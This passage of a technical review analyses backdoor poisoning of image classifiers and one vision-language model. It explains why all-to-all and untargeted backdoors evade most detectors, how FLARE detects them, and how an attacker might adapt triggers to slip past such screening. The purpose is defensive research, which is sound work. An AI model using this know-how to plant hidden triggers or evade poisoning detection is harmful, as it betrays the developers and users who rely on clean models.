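| Fine-pruning | 1.3 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 47.1 | 5.8 |

All six defences worked reasonably well against the attack with one target label. With ten, five of them left a success rate above 72%.

In between, the defences failed at very different points. A second target label was enough to defeat anti-backdoor learning, while V&B still reduced the success rate to 4.6%. Wang and colleagues say that both rely on poisoned samples being learned faster. Since the two did not fail together, other parts of their procedures must matter too. The averages for IBD-PSC at X = 5 and X = 8 have standard deviations of about 35 points, because it removed most of the backdoor in some runs and very little in others. Fine-pruning varied even more at X = 8, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

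Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger for each class and looks for one class whose trigger is unusually small. The target class stood out at X = 1, but no class did at larger values of X, for reasons that have little to do with learning speed. With two target labels, the square sends only some of the classes to each target, so this small change no longer makes the model assign every image to one class. With ten, every class is a target, so none is left for comparison.

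*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves a related limit. For a network with two classes, Neural Cleanse's outlier score is always 0.67, far below its cut-off of 2. Two values are always equally far from their median, so neither can be an outlier.

### One shared trigger or one trigger per target

Having several target labels doesn't by itself make an attack hard to detect. Wang and colleagues compared their attack, which uses one shared trigger, with an earlier attack, One-to-N, which uses a separate trigger for each target label. The One-to-N triggers were patches of different intensities, and the poisoning rate was again 5%. After IBD-PSC, One-to-N's success rate was below 40% with 2, 5, 8 and 10 target labels, while the shared-trigger attack's was below 40% only with 2.

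In the score model, if each trigger has its own target, each can also have its own set of numbers b, so a marked image gets its trigger's target label whatever its class. The attack is then several all-to-one attacks in one dataset. If the targets share a trigger, the image's class has to determine which target label it gets.

The comparison is useful, but it covers only one defence, and a success rate just under 40% is still far above the 0.6% that IBD-PSC achieved against a single target label. Splitting the poisoned images among several triggers also leaves fewer examples of each trigger, which may affect both the attack and the defence.

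### Repairing the network can still work

Fine-pruning has the odd results in the table, working against one target label, mostly failing against two and five, and working again against ten. Wang and colleagues argue that pruning should work less well when X is greater than 1, because the network processes a cat image with the trigger much like an ordinary cat image before it applies the trigger's effect, so few neurons serve only the backdoor. That may explain the failures at X = 2 and X = 5, but it doesn't fit the 5.8% at X = 10.

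Hou and colleagues also found that fine-pruning worked against all-to-all attacks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the success rates of seven such attacks to between 5% and 9%, although benign accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points. Three other methods that repair a trained network reduced the success rates to about 7% or less. On Tiny-ImageNet, all-to-all attacks succeeded about 1% of the time or less after fine-pruning, which hardly affected benign accuracy. The four all-to-one attacks on the same dataset still succeeded more than 95% of the time after pruning.

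So an all-to-all backdoor can be hard to find in the data but easy to remove from the network. One possible explanation is that the network will classify a marked cat as a cat again once it loses either its response to the trigger or the connection between that response and the class. Pruning the apparent trigger detectors in the all-to-all *BadNets* network, for instance, would have that effect. On Tiny-ImageNet, the backdoors were also weak to begin with.

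### The attacker needs more poisoned samples

A harder rule also lowers the attack's success rate. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, which is 100 images on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 87.8% with one target label, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. With one target, the network can learn the same link from all 100 images, but with ten it has only about ten images from which to learn that a marked cat is a "deer".

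The drop in attack success is larger on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. At a 10% poisoning rate, Hou and colleagues measured all-to-all success rates of 23% for BadNets, 29% for Trojan and 49% for Blend. The same triggers succeeded at least 96% of the time with one target label.

The smaller number of examples per class doesn't fully explain this. A poisoning rate of 10% gives each Tiny-ImageNet class about 50 marked images. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues reached 75.9% with about 25 per class, using the ordinary shift by one. The classes in Tiny-ImageNet are also harder to recognise, and an attack whose label depends on the class suffers from every misrecognition. (Hou and colleagues give the benign accuracy of these three undefended networks as 58% to 60% in one table and 68% to 70% in another, so it isn't clear how large this effect is.)

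The choice of class mapping changes these figures. Wang and colleagues raised the success rate by an average of 6.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16.4 on CIFAR-100 by grouping similar classes and mapping each group to a dissimilar target.

The type of trigger may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues found that patches worked better than patterns blended over the whole image when X was 5. They suggest that a blended pattern obscures the benign features, which the network needs for both the attacker's rule and the ordinary task. In Hou and colleagues' all-to-all tests, however, Blend did slightly better than BadNets on CIFAR-10 and much better on Tiny-ImageNet.

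### When anti-backdoor learning does stop the attack

Adding target labels alone doesn't reliably defeat anti-backdoor learning. With two or more targets, the attack still succeeded 78% to 86% of the time after this defence at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 2% to 4% of the time at 0.2%. With ten targets at the 0.2% rate, attack success was 2.3% after anti-backdoor learning and between 14% and 41% after the other five defences.

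Taken at face value, this means that anti-backdoor learning finds hard-to-learn samples best when there are fewest of them. That would be strange. A different explanation is that its unusual training schedule keeps the network from learning the rule in the first place. Wang and colleagues' results with an optimised mapping and five target labels help to compare the two:

| Poisoning rate | Success, ordinary training | Success, anti-backdoor learning |
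|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 73.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.4% | 83.1% | 43.7% |
| 0.6% | 85.3% | 72.3% |

With a random mapping, which is harder to learn, the success rates after the defence were 2.4%, 8.2% and 51.2%. If the defence worked by picking out samples that the network learns easily, the easier mapping should have had lower success rates than the random one. At 0.4% and 0.6%, it had higher ones. This fits the explanation that the defence mostly prevents the network from learning a rule that has very few examples. Settling the question would require counting the poisoned images among the 1% that the defence isolates, or running the same training schedule without the unlearning step.

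A second conflict concerns high poisoning rates. Hou and colleagues report that, at a 10% poisoning rate, all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of only 12% after anti-backdoor learning. Wang and colleagues found 79% at a 5% poisoning rate. They had lowered the learning rate of the unlearning stage to 0.0001 because the original setting damaged accuracy on clean data. The lower learning rate may have made the unlearning too weak for ten target labels, although it was strong enough for one.

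The 12% figure may also be unreliable. Hou and colleagues' success rates after anti-backdoor learning were between 11.8% and 12.6% for all seven all-to-all attacks, a strangely narrow range for such different triggers. With one target label, success rates after the same defence ranged from 0% to 85%. For WaNet, the success rate and benign accuracy after the defence are identical to the last digit in the all-to-one and all-to-all rows, which looks like a copying error. The two papers therefore don't establish how well anti-backdoor learning works against all-to-all attacks when many samples are poisoned.

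### How five detectors perform on all-to-all attacks

Screening results are more consistent. Hou and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 detector comparison in the same setup with seven all-to-all attacks. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images that the detector flagged, followed by the share of benign images:

| Attack | Activation clustering | SCALE-UP | MSPC | IBD-PSC | Confusion training |
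|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% / 10% | 20% / 20% | 12% / 17% | 8% / 6% | 4% / 3% |
| Blend | 0% / 10% | 4% / 28% | 13% / 17% | 13% / 3% | 15% / 3% |
| Trojan | 0% / 10% | 29% / 29% | 15% / 16% | 26% / 5% | 16% / 0.5% |
| WaNet | 0% / 10% | 5% / 25% | 13% / 16% | 13% / 0.5% | 12% / 9% |
| IAD | 0% / 10% | 23% / 15% | 11% / 13% | 35% / 0.7% | 6% / 0.2% |
| ISSBA | 0% / 10% | 33% / 19% | 12% / 15% | 13% / 0.5% | 12% / 15% |
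| SIBA | 0% / 10% | 26% / 26% | 12% / 11% | 10% / 5% | 0.4% / 4% |

No detector found more than 35% of the poisoned images, while most had found nearly all of them in the all-to-one versions. On Tiny-ImageNet, none found more than 3%. When Hou and colleagues removed the flagged images from the CIFAR-10 data and retrained, the attack success rate stayed above 60% for six of the attacks. It was lower only for SIBA, which reached just 56% without any defence.

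In many cases, SCALE-UP and MSPC were no more likely to flag poisoned images than benign ones, and sometimes less likely. IBD-PSC could still partly distinguish the two. Under IAD, it flagged about 1,750 poisoned images and 300 benign ones, so roughly 85% of the flagged images were poisoned. It caught far too few to clean the dataset, but the result suggests that the network's predictions were unusually stable for some poisoned images.

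Some of these entries may be wrong, because the IBD-PSC figures for WaNet and ISSBA are identical to two decimal places, and so are the MSPC and confusion training figures for ISSBA. The other entries are also low, so the overall result doesn't depend on these.

Confusion training was bound to struggle, since it works only if the trigger alone determines the label.

Activation clustering found almost no poisoned images. Under every attack, it flagged about 4,500 benign images, almost exactly the number of benign images left in one CIFAR-10 class. Benign accuracy after retraining fell from about 93% to about 83%, as you would expect if a whole class had lost its benign images.

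If this is what happened, the roughly 500 poisoned images with that label must have formed a separate group, which the detector kept while discarding the benign images. The method is supposed to discard the smaller group, so this account doesn't fully explain the figures. The zeros are again weak evidence that the poisoned and benign images had mixed.

### Does the network notice the trigger late?

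Failed detection does not show that the network learned the trigger slowly. Hou and colleagues looked more directly at what the network learns, and concluded that the assumption that triggers are easier to learn than benign features fails for all-to-all attacks. Their evidence supports this if "learn" means learning the whole rule that assigns labels from the trigger and the image's class, but we can conclude much less from it about how easily the network learns the trigger itself.

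They began by tracking the success rates of BadNets and WaNet over the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10. With one target label, both rates quickly approached 100%. In the all-to-all versions, the success rate stayed below benign accuracy.

Benign accuracy is roughly the ceiling for the success rate of an all-to-all attack, because the network has to recognise a cat to label a marked cat "deer". If it recognises 70% of test images at some point in training and correctly applies the shift to all of them, the success rate is 70%. Any mistake with the trigger or the shift lowers it further. The success rate should therefore be below benign accuracy even if the network learned to detect the trigger in the first epoch.

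The size of the gap between benign accuracy and attack success is more informative. After full training, Hou and colleagues measured an all-to-all success rate of 93.2% for ISSBA, with a benign accuracy of 93.7%, and 83.4% for BadNets, with a benign accuracy of 92.7%. Under ISSBA, the network applied the rule to nearly every image it could recognise. SIBA succeeded only 55.6% of the time, with a benign accuracy of 93.7%. The same trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time with one target label, so the network could detect it, and the all-to-all version was probably weaker because its rule is harder.

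A better test of timing would record when the network stops assigning marked test images to their true class. If the network had learned to detect the square but hadn't learned the rule, its confidence that a marked cat is a cat might fall before it started classifying the image as a deer. The attack success rate would not capture this stage.

The loss curves have the same limitation, although with ten target labels their height partly indicates whether the network reacts to the square. A network that ignores the square and is confident of the true class has a loss of about 5, while one that reacts to the square by guessing evenly among the labels has a loss of 2.3.

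In Hou and colleagues' Grad-CAM heat maps for all-to-all attacks, the highlighted area moved away from the trigger towards the benign features and was larger than for the same image without the trigger. This is good evidence that the prediction no longer depends on the trigger alone. The trigger still matters, because without the square the network would have classified the same image as a cat.

In Hou and colleagues' perturbation test, amplifying the pixels or changing the network's weights lowered its confidence in the original label by nearly 1 for all-to-all poisoned images, about as much as for benign ones. They take this as a sign that the network has trouble overfitting to these samples. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation kept the network from recognizing the image's class, which it needs to choose the attack's label. It could still have detected the trigger perfectly.

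The best evidence that the network responds to the trigger comes from its hidden layers. Hou and colleagues plotted the activations of 2,000 random training images at several depths using t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions. Under all-to-all BadNets, poisoned and benign images separated in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but the separation faded in deeper layers.

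This pattern makes sense if the network detects the square early and combines it with the class later. By the end, the network gives a marked cat and a real deer the same label, so their activations probably differ less.

Each map captures a single moment, so the maps can't show how early in *training* the network learned to detect the square. A white square also changes the shallow-layer activations of any network, even one trained only on clean images. A comparison with a clean network would show how much of the separation comes from learning the backdoor.

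Under all-to-all WaNet, the two groups did not visibly separate in most layers. But the attack had an 88% success rate, so the network must have represented the warp somewhere, and a two-dimensional plot can fail to show it.

The evidence is therefore strong that networks learn an all-to-all rule more slowly than an all-to-one rule, and that they cannot apply the all-to-all rule without the benign features. It is uncertain whether they also learn to detect the trigger later than in an all-to-one attack. The gradient argument gives some reason to think they do, but none of these experiments measured trigger detection separately.

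### Source-specific backdoors

In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images from classes that the attacker has chosen. For example, the model might classify a cat with the trigger as a dog but still classify a truck with the trigger as a truck. As in an all-to-all attack, the label depends on both the trigger and the class, but the rule is closer to a logical AND, because the label changes only if the image is a cat and carries the trigger.

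Unlike XOR, this rule fits the additive score model. Suppose that the correct class scores 5, a cat image also scores 3 for "dog" because cats and dogs look alike, and all other scores are 0. If the trigger adds 4 to "dog", a marked cat scores 7 for "dog" and 5 for "cat", while a marked truck scores 4 for "dog" and 5 for "truck". The amount the trigger adds has to stay between 2 and 5, whereas in an all-to-one attack it would have no upper limit.

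If the only marked images in the training data are cats labelled "dog", the network can learn to label any marked image "dog". *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls this "collateral damage". Earlier experiments had found that a backdoor with one source class can also send marked images from other classes to the target. This supports the idea behind the assumption, since the network learned the simpler rule when the data allowed it. An attacker who wants the trigger to work only on cats can add cover samples, such as marked trucks labelled "truck".

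Xiang and colleagues also point out that an all-to-all attack consists of K attacks with the same trigger, each with its own source and target class. The additive model can fit any one of these attacks, but it can't fit all of them together because their source and target classes form a cycle. Each attack also limits the collateral damage from the others, because a marked truck labelled "airplane" trains the network not to classify every marked image as "deer".

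Qiu and colleagues write that most defences, including Neural Cleanse, are ineffective against source-specific backdoors. They did not test this, as all their experiments used triggers that work on every class. The claim is plausible for methods that rely on the trigger overriding any image. But the trigger in a source-specific attack still leads to a single label, so detectors that fail on all-to-all attacks may fail less often here.

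## Untargeted attacks, where triggered images get random labels

In an untargeted attack, a network can detect the trigger and recognise a cat in the picture but still can't work out the label, because the attacker chose it at random. The network can learn only that what the picture shows no longer predicts the label when the trigger is present.

### A watermark for datasets

*Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022) proposed the attack as a way to prove ownership of a dataset. Owners of public image datasets often allow only academic use, and may want to know whether a company has trained a commercial model on their images. An owner can poison some of the images before releasing them and later send triggered images to the company's model. If the trigger disrupts the model's predictions, the company probably used the dataset.

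Earlier watermarks of this kind used an all-to-one backdoor. Honest users also end up with backdoored models, and anyone who learns the trigger can make those models classify an image as, say, an airplane. Li and colleagues want triggered images to get scattered predictions, so that nobody can choose the label. They call this harmless, which seems too strong, since a car that reads a marked stop sign as a random other sign is still dangerous.

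In the random-label version, the owner assigns each marked image a label drawn uniformly at random. The ownership test then measures how much the trigger lowers the probability that the suspect model gives to an image's true class. An average drop significantly larger than 0.25 counts as evidence of copying. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, the drop was 0.76 for a model trained on the watermarked data and 0.002 for a clean model.

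*BadNets* had already used random labels in its traffic-sign experiment, although Li and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all earlier backdoor attacks were targeted. Gu and colleagues drew only incorrect labels, so the network could learn to avoid the correct one. A network that guessed evenly among the three sign classes would have misclassified about 67% of the marked signs, while theirs misclassified 98.7%. It had to recognise the sign to avoid the correct label so reliably, which means its behaviour still depended on the image's class.

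### Measuring how far predictions scatter

The misclassification rate does not show whether predictions on triggered images are spread across classes. Random guessing among K classes gets 1 − 1/K of the images wrong, or 90% with ten classes. A network that labels every triggered image "airplane" also gets 90% wrong if the ten classes are equally common.

Li and colleagues therefore take the marked test images of each class, count how the predictions spread over the labels, and average the entropy of these spreads:

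D = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) · H(Pⱼ)

Pⱼ is the distribution of predicted labels for marked images of class j, nⱼ is the number of such images, and N is the total. D is zero if all marked images within each class get the same label, even if cats get one label and trucks get another. An all-to-all attack that works perfectly would therefore score zero, although its predictions cover all ten labels.

The largest possible value is ln K, assuming natural logarithms, which fit the published figures. Raising e to the power D then gives an effective number of equally likely labels. For CIFAR-10:

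| Attack | Success rate | D | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| WaNet, one target | 95.5% | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Random labels | 92.3% | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| Untargeted, correct labels | 89.8% | 1.26 | 3.5 |

With random labels, the network's predictions were scattered almost as widely as possible. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, though, it misclassified only 82% of marked images, compared with 98% for random guessing, so it still often recognised the true class. The 82% figure is rough because it appears to come from just 50 test images.

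### An untargeted attack with correct labels

A wrong label can give a poisoned image away, so Li and colleagues also designed a version that leaves all the labels correct. The owner makes small, invisible changes to the training images, different for each image, and uses a visible patch only at test time. They choose the changes to maximise

(loss on images with the visible patch) + λ · (entropy of the predictions on those images)

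for a network that has trained on the altered data. The first term rewards wrong answers, and the second rewards uncertain ones. Since each choice of changes produces a different network, they alternate between training a network and adjusting the images.

This version misclassified 90% of marked CIFAR-10 images, but the predictions concentrated on the equivalent of 3.5 labels, so someone who knew the trigger could partly predict the result. It also lowered benign accuracy from 92.5% to 87.0%. Success rates ranged from 4% for the smallest patch to 98% for the largest. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results also vary considerably between training runs.

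The assumption that triggers are easier to learn than benign features hardly applies here. The visible patch never appears in the training set, so the data don't link it to any label. The network can fit the altered images using their benign features. Li and colleagues also select the images with the largest gradients, which tend to be the ones the network fits worst, so a search for unusually low losses would probably miss them.

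### The loss cannot fall below ln K without memorisation

With random labels, every label is equally likely for a marked image. If the network gives label j the probability pⱼ, its expected loss on the image is

−(1/K) · Σⱼ ln pⱼ

The average cross-entropy loss on images with uniformly random labels is smallest when the network gives all K classes equal probability. The minimum is ln K, which is 2.30 for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 5.30 for Tiny-ImageNet's 200. If the attacker draws only incorrect labels, a network that recognises the true class can rule it out, but this lowers the minimum for ten classes only to ln 9, or 2.20.

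Detecting the white square does not help an untrained network lower its loss, because that loss is already about ln K. The same is true in an all-to-all attack with ten targets.

This changes once the network has learned to recognise the classes. Suppose it gives the true class a probability of 94% and ignores the square. The marked images that keep their correct label by chance have a loss of 0.06, but the other nine in ten have a loss of about 5.1, so the average is 4.6. The network can now halve this to 2.3 by ignoring the image's class whenever the square is present.

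The additive score model can't represent this solution. Adding the same amount to every label's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering the score of "cat" would help with marked cats, but it would hurt on marked trucks that the attacker labelled "cat". The trigger has to shrink the class scores instead:

(1 − s·t) · a(j, c)

where t is again 1 if the trigger is present, and s is a number between 0 and 1. At s = 1, a marked image scores 0 for every label, which gives the uniform prediction.

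One number is therefore enough, as in the all-to-one attack. In that attack the trigger is useful from the start, but with random labels s has nothing to shrink until the network has learned some benign features, so the model predicts that the network will start using the trigger later. A real network may detect the square earlier for other reasons, so the prediction needs to be tested experimentally.

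### Memorising individual images

The network has to memorise the labels of individual images to push the training loss below ln K. If the attacker labelled one marked cat "frog" and another "ship", the network must tell the two photographs apart by details that have nothing to do with being a cat. Kaneko's language models similarly fitted most of the training examples for the hard trigger but performed at chance on new ones.

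Memorising labels gives the network no reliable way to label a new marked image. The network may still label it confidently because the image resembles one from training, and predictions then scatter across the test set. Scattered predictions can therefore come from a network that is uncertain about every marked image or from one that confidently gives different images different labels.

Hou and colleagues' perturbation test suggests that their networks became confident in their predictions for poisoned images. The perturbations lowered the network's confidence in its original prediction by close to 1 for these images, as in the all-to-all attacks. A network that ignores the class gives each label a probability of about 0.1, so its confidence can fall by at most about 0.1.

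Memorisation is the most likely explanation if these were training images. The heat maps fit this explanation, because the highlighted regions moved away from the trigger towards the rest of the picture, which would contain the details that distinguish one cat photograph from another. The network's accuracy on the random labels would be more direct evidence, but Hou and colleagues do not report it.

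They conclude that the assumption fails for untargeted attacks. This is true almost by definition for the labels, since a trigger can't predict a random label, but it doesn't show how early in training the network starts to detect the trigger.

### Why low-loss isolation selects benign images

Anti-backdoor learning isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Suppose again that the network recognises the classes but ignores the square, and that the attacker has poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. About 500 of these keep their correct label by chance. Their losses are like those of the 45,000 benign images, while the other 4,500 poisoned images have very high losses.

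If the defender isolates 500 images from this low-loss pool of 45,500, about five or six will be marked, compared with 50 in a random selection of the same size from the whole dataset. Those five or six also have correct labels, so removing them does not weaken the backdoor. If the network has learned to disregard the class when the square is present, even these images will have a loss of about 2.3, and the isolated set will probably contain no marked images.

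The defence would then unlearn benign images. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, because Hou and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning only on attacks with target labels. The model could eventually memorise the triggered images and so lower their loss, but probably long after the early epochs in which the defence looks for them. Until then, the mislabelled ones should have some of the highest losses in the dataset, as ordinary labelling mistakes do.

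### How five detectors perform on untargeted attacks

Hou and colleagues ran the same five detectors on seven untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 10% of the training set poisoned. Each cell shows the share of poisoned images that the detector flagged, then the share of benign images:

| Attack | Activation clustering | SCALE-UP | MSPC | IBD-PSC | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
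| BadNets | 0.7% / 10% | 8% / 23% | 9% / 10% | 7% / 7% | 0.1% / 0% |
| Blend | 0% / 10% | 16% / 30% | 16% / 16% | 9% / 10% | 10% / 14% |
| Trojan | 0.2% / 10% | 10% / 22% | 11% / 9% | 3% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 2% |
| WaNet | 0.3% / 10% | 6% / 26% | 9% / 13% | 9% / 4% | 6% / 8% |
| IAD | 0% / 10% | 10% / 14% | 9% / 15% | 8% / 4% | 3% / 5% |
| ISSBA | 0.2% / 10% | 8% / 21% | 10% / 15% | 9% / 8% | 2% / 6% |
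| SIBA | 0.2% / 10% | 7% / 21% | 8% / 11% | 6% / 6% | 2% / 5% |

No detector found more than 16.5% of the poisoned images. In 28 of the 35 cases, the detector flagged a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the benign ones, so removing images at random would have worked better. When Hou and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was still between 73% and 93%. On Tiny-ImageNet, activation clustering found 9.4% of the images poisoned by the Trojan attack, and every other detection rate was below 4%.

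SCALE-UP flagged benign images more often than triggered ones under every attack. This makes sense if the network predicts a triggered image's label from memorised details, because brightening the image destroys those details. Confusion training was bound to fail again because the trigger carries no information about the label.

Activation clustering probably discarded one class's benign images, as it seemed to do in the all-to-all tests, so its failure is again weak evidence about whether the poisoned images form a separate group.

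Repairing the trained network may not remove the backdoor either. Li and colleagues retrained the final layers of their watermarked networks on 5,000 benign images, and the trigger still caused misclassification more than 55% of the time. After heavy pruning, the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time. The pruning result is weaker evidence, because heavy pruning also ruined accuracy on benign images, and a damaged network makes mistakes even without a backdoor.

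### What counts as a successful attack

The success rates in these experiments need a baseline, because a trigger can also cause mistakes simply by damaging the picture. Hou and colleagues measured the "attack success rate" of the same triggers on a benign network that had never seen a poisoned image:

| Attack | Benign network | Network with the untargeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.5% | 92.5% |
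| Blend | 69.6% | 80.8% |
| Trojan | 5.8% | 92.0% |
| WaNet | 2.5% | 75.6% |
| IAD | 21.0% | 90.8% |
| ISSBA | 0.2% | 80.7% |
| SIBA | 51.0% | 90.7% |

For Blend, the pattern's "success rate" is only 11 percentage points higher on the backdoored network than on a benign one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this problem. After their detector had removed more than 99% of the images poisoned by Blend, the retrained network still had a "success rate" of 64%, which is below the benign baseline.

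The damage is easy to overlook in an all-to-one attack, where a misclassified image counts as a success only if the network predicts "airplane". Blend's success rate on the benign network was therefore only 0.4%. BadNets, Trojan, WaNet and ISSBA show the effect of the untargeted backdoor itself much more clearly, because their triggers barely affect a benign network.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure. Hou and colleagues define success as classification into the target label, but an untargeted attack has no target label. The measure can't be misclassification, because the benign network misclassifies 5.8% of unmarked test images, and adding a small white square would hardly reduce this to 0.5%. It can't be how often the output matches a randomly drawn label either, since no network could match one more than about 10% of the time.

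The figures would make sense if they covered only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. Li and colleagues report such a measure alongside the ordinary one. The 0.5% would then mean that adding the square makes the network misclassify only one in 200 of these images.

It is also unclear how the random labels were chosen. Hou and colleagues describe them as incorrect in one place, but elsewhere define them as a uniform draw from all ten classes, which can include the correct one. Uniform guessing would give a success rate of 90%. The measured rates of 75.6% to 92.5% are close to that, but they don't show which rule the experiments used.

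### Whether the network notices the trigger early

Hou and colleagues found success rates close to 0% for untargeted BadNets and WaNet during the first ten epochs. If success meant any misclassification, this would be impossible, because the network still makes many mistakes on images without the trigger. Counting only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger also resolves this problem. Under this definition, the curves mean that adding the trigger rarely changed a correct prediction.

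A predicted label can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change enormously, so this does not show that the network had yet to start learning the trigger. Suppose that s has reached 0.9 in the score model. A marked cat's score for "cat" has dropped from 5 to 0.5, and its probability from 94% to about 15%. Every other label has about 9%, so the network still predicts "cat" and the attack counts as a failure. Yet the expected loss on marked images is already 2.32, almost the minimum of 2.30. The network has therefore learned nearly everything it can about the trigger while the success rate is still zero.

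The ownership test uses a better measure, which is how much the probability of the true class drops when the trigger is added. In this example it drops by 79 percentage points. Recording the drop after every epoch would show when the network starts responding to the trigger, and doing the same for an all-to-one attack would give a fair comparison. Neither Li and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report this drop during training.

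The maps of hidden activations suggest that the network detects the trigger at some point, but they can't show the timing either. Under untargeted BadNets, poisoned and benign images separated in the shallow and middle layers, and Hou and colleagues describe the separation as fading in deeper layers only for the all-to-all version. That difference is plausible, because triggered images with random labels don't belong with any one class.

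### A random choice among three targets

A more recent experiment also used randomly assigned targets, but the task was much easier to learn. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes an image and produces text, to write captions. They randomly assigned each poisoned image one of three target texts with different meanings.

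The trigger produced the three texts 20.5%, 40.6% and 38.8% of the time, so almost every marked image led to one of them. Yang and colleagues then removed the backdoor from the model's weights. They compared how the weights changed during the suspect fine-tuning with how they change during a few steps of training on 64 clean examples, and deleted the directions of change that had no close counterpart in the clean training. All three success rates fell to 0%, and the quality of ordinary captions did not drop.

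The trigger still reveals a great deal about the answer, even though random assignment makes this look like an untargeted attack. In a ten-class image classifier, if triggered images were randomly assigned one of three labels, a network could lower its loss from ln 10 (2.30) to ln 3 (1.10) by detecting the trigger, without recognising the image. A random choice among all ten labels would offer no such gain. The trigger is even more informative in the captioning task, because the model would hardly ever write any of the target texts for an ordinary image.

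Yang and colleagues argue that the model must store a shortcut that doesn't depend on the image's content, whether the attacker uses one target or several. This is reasonable when the targets are three fixed texts. But with fully random labels, the network would have to suppress its ordinary answer or memorise individual images, and their experiment doesn't test whether deleting a few directions would undo that. Their method also repairs a trained model without identifying the poisoned training samples, so it can't help a defender clean the dataset.

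## Detectors that do not need the trigger to be easier

A detector can also look for poisoned images without assuming that the network learns them first or that the trigger alone decides the label. It must then rely on some other difference between poisoned and benign images, and researchers need to test whether that difference remains when the labelling rule changes. Few papers test this. Wang and colleagues find that most defences focus on attacks with one target label and that papers rarely discuss multi-target attacks.

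Hou and colleagues test all three rules with their own detector, FLARE. It builds on their observation that marked and unmarked images can separate in a network's shallow and middle layers even when they are hard to tell apart by the predictions and the last hidden layer.

### How FLARE describes an image

The defender trains a network on the suspect dataset, passes every training image through it, and records the activations in all the hidden layers. In a convolutional layer, these activations form feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image.

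Feature maps have different scales, so an activation of 4 can be extreme in one map and ordinary in another. FLARE makes them comparable with the statistics that batch normalisation collects for each map, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. An activation a becomes a value proportional to

exp(−(a − μ)² / (2σ²))

which is the height of a bell curve. Ordinary activations get high values, and activations far from the mean in either direction get values close to zero. (The preprint's formula appears to lack the square in the exponent. This is presumably a misprint, because without the square an unusually low activation would get the highest value of all.)

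FLARE then keeps only the smallest value in each map, which is the most abnormal on this scale, and joins these values across all layers. This gives several thousand numbers per image with a ResNet-18.

Keeping the extreme value helps with small triggers. When a 3×3 filter slides over a CIFAR-10 image with a white square in the corner, only 16 of its 1,024 positions touch the square, so the map's average would hardly change. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1, and the filter's response is 4 at one of these positions and between −1 and 1 everywhere else. The smallest value of the exponential is then about 0.0003, compared with at least 0.6 without the square. Benign images also produce some extreme activations, so the evidence has to come from the pattern across many maps.

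These numbers don't include the image's label. Apart from the labels' influence on which filters the network learned, a cat image with the trigger gets the same numbers whether the attacker labeled it "airplane", "deer" or "ship". FLARE therefore has a better chance against all-to-all and untargeted attacks than a detector that tests how stable the trigger makes a prediction.

### Choosing the layers and the cluster

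FLARE reduces these descriptions to fewer dimensions and splits the whole dataset into two clusters. Activation clustering handles each label separately, so in an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 it has to search for ten groups of about 500 poisoned images each, whereas FLARE can search for all 5,000 together.

Training pushes the late layers to separate the classes, which can obscure the difference between marked and benign images. Airplanes and cats may be further apart in these layers than marked and unmarked cats, so a two-way split could put vehicles in one cluster and animals in the other. FLARE therefore drops the last layers until the benign images form a single cluster. The defender doesn't know which images are benign, so FLARE tests for this by applying a preset threshold to the clusters themselves.

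When Hou and colleagues removed layer selection, FLARE flagged 20.15% of the benign images instead of none. On CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, 20.15% is about 9,100 images, roughly the number of benign images in two of the ten classes. The clustering may have separated two classes from the rest, but this is a guess because Hou and colleagues don't name the attack they used.

FLARE then treats the more stable cluster as poisoned. A cluster is more stable the longer it stays in one piece as the clustering requires its members to be closer and closer together. Marked images share the trigger, so their abnormal activations should form a compact group, while benign images vary much more. Unlike the size rule in activation clustering, this rule doesn't require the poisoned images to be the smaller group.

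### FLARE's results

On CIFAR-10, FLARE found between 95.76% and 100% of the poisoned images in the all-to-all attacks and between 80.52% and 100% in the untargeted ones. None of the five earlier detectors found more than 35% in the all-to-all attacks or 16.5% in the untargeted ones.

The lowest detection rate, 80.52%, still leaves about 970 of 5,000 poisoned images in the dataset, or 2% of what remains after screening. These may be enough to plant an untargeted backdoor, depending on the trigger.

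Hou and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 2% and 10%. On CIFAR-10, 2% is still 1,000 images, while some of the attacks described earlier worked with 100 or 150. A group that small could be harder to find by clustering, particularly if the images share only a weak trigger.

The test against Adaptive-Patch, which uses cover samples, is more demanding. FLARE found 92.10% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.05% of the benign ones. Activation clustering and SPECTRE found no poisoned images in Qi and colleagues' tests, but those tests used a smaller network, so the comparison isn't exact. FLARE's use of earlier layers may explain the difference.

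However, Adaptive-Patch was not designed to evade FLARE. An attacker who knew about FLARE could try to make the marked images differ from one another in the early layers as well, for instance by optimising a different trigger for each image. That would probably make the backdoor harder to learn, but how much harder would have to be measured.

### What FLARE still assumes

FLARE assumes that, in at least some hidden layers, triggered images produce activations that are close to each other and different from those of benign images. It doesn't assume that the network learns the trigger easily.

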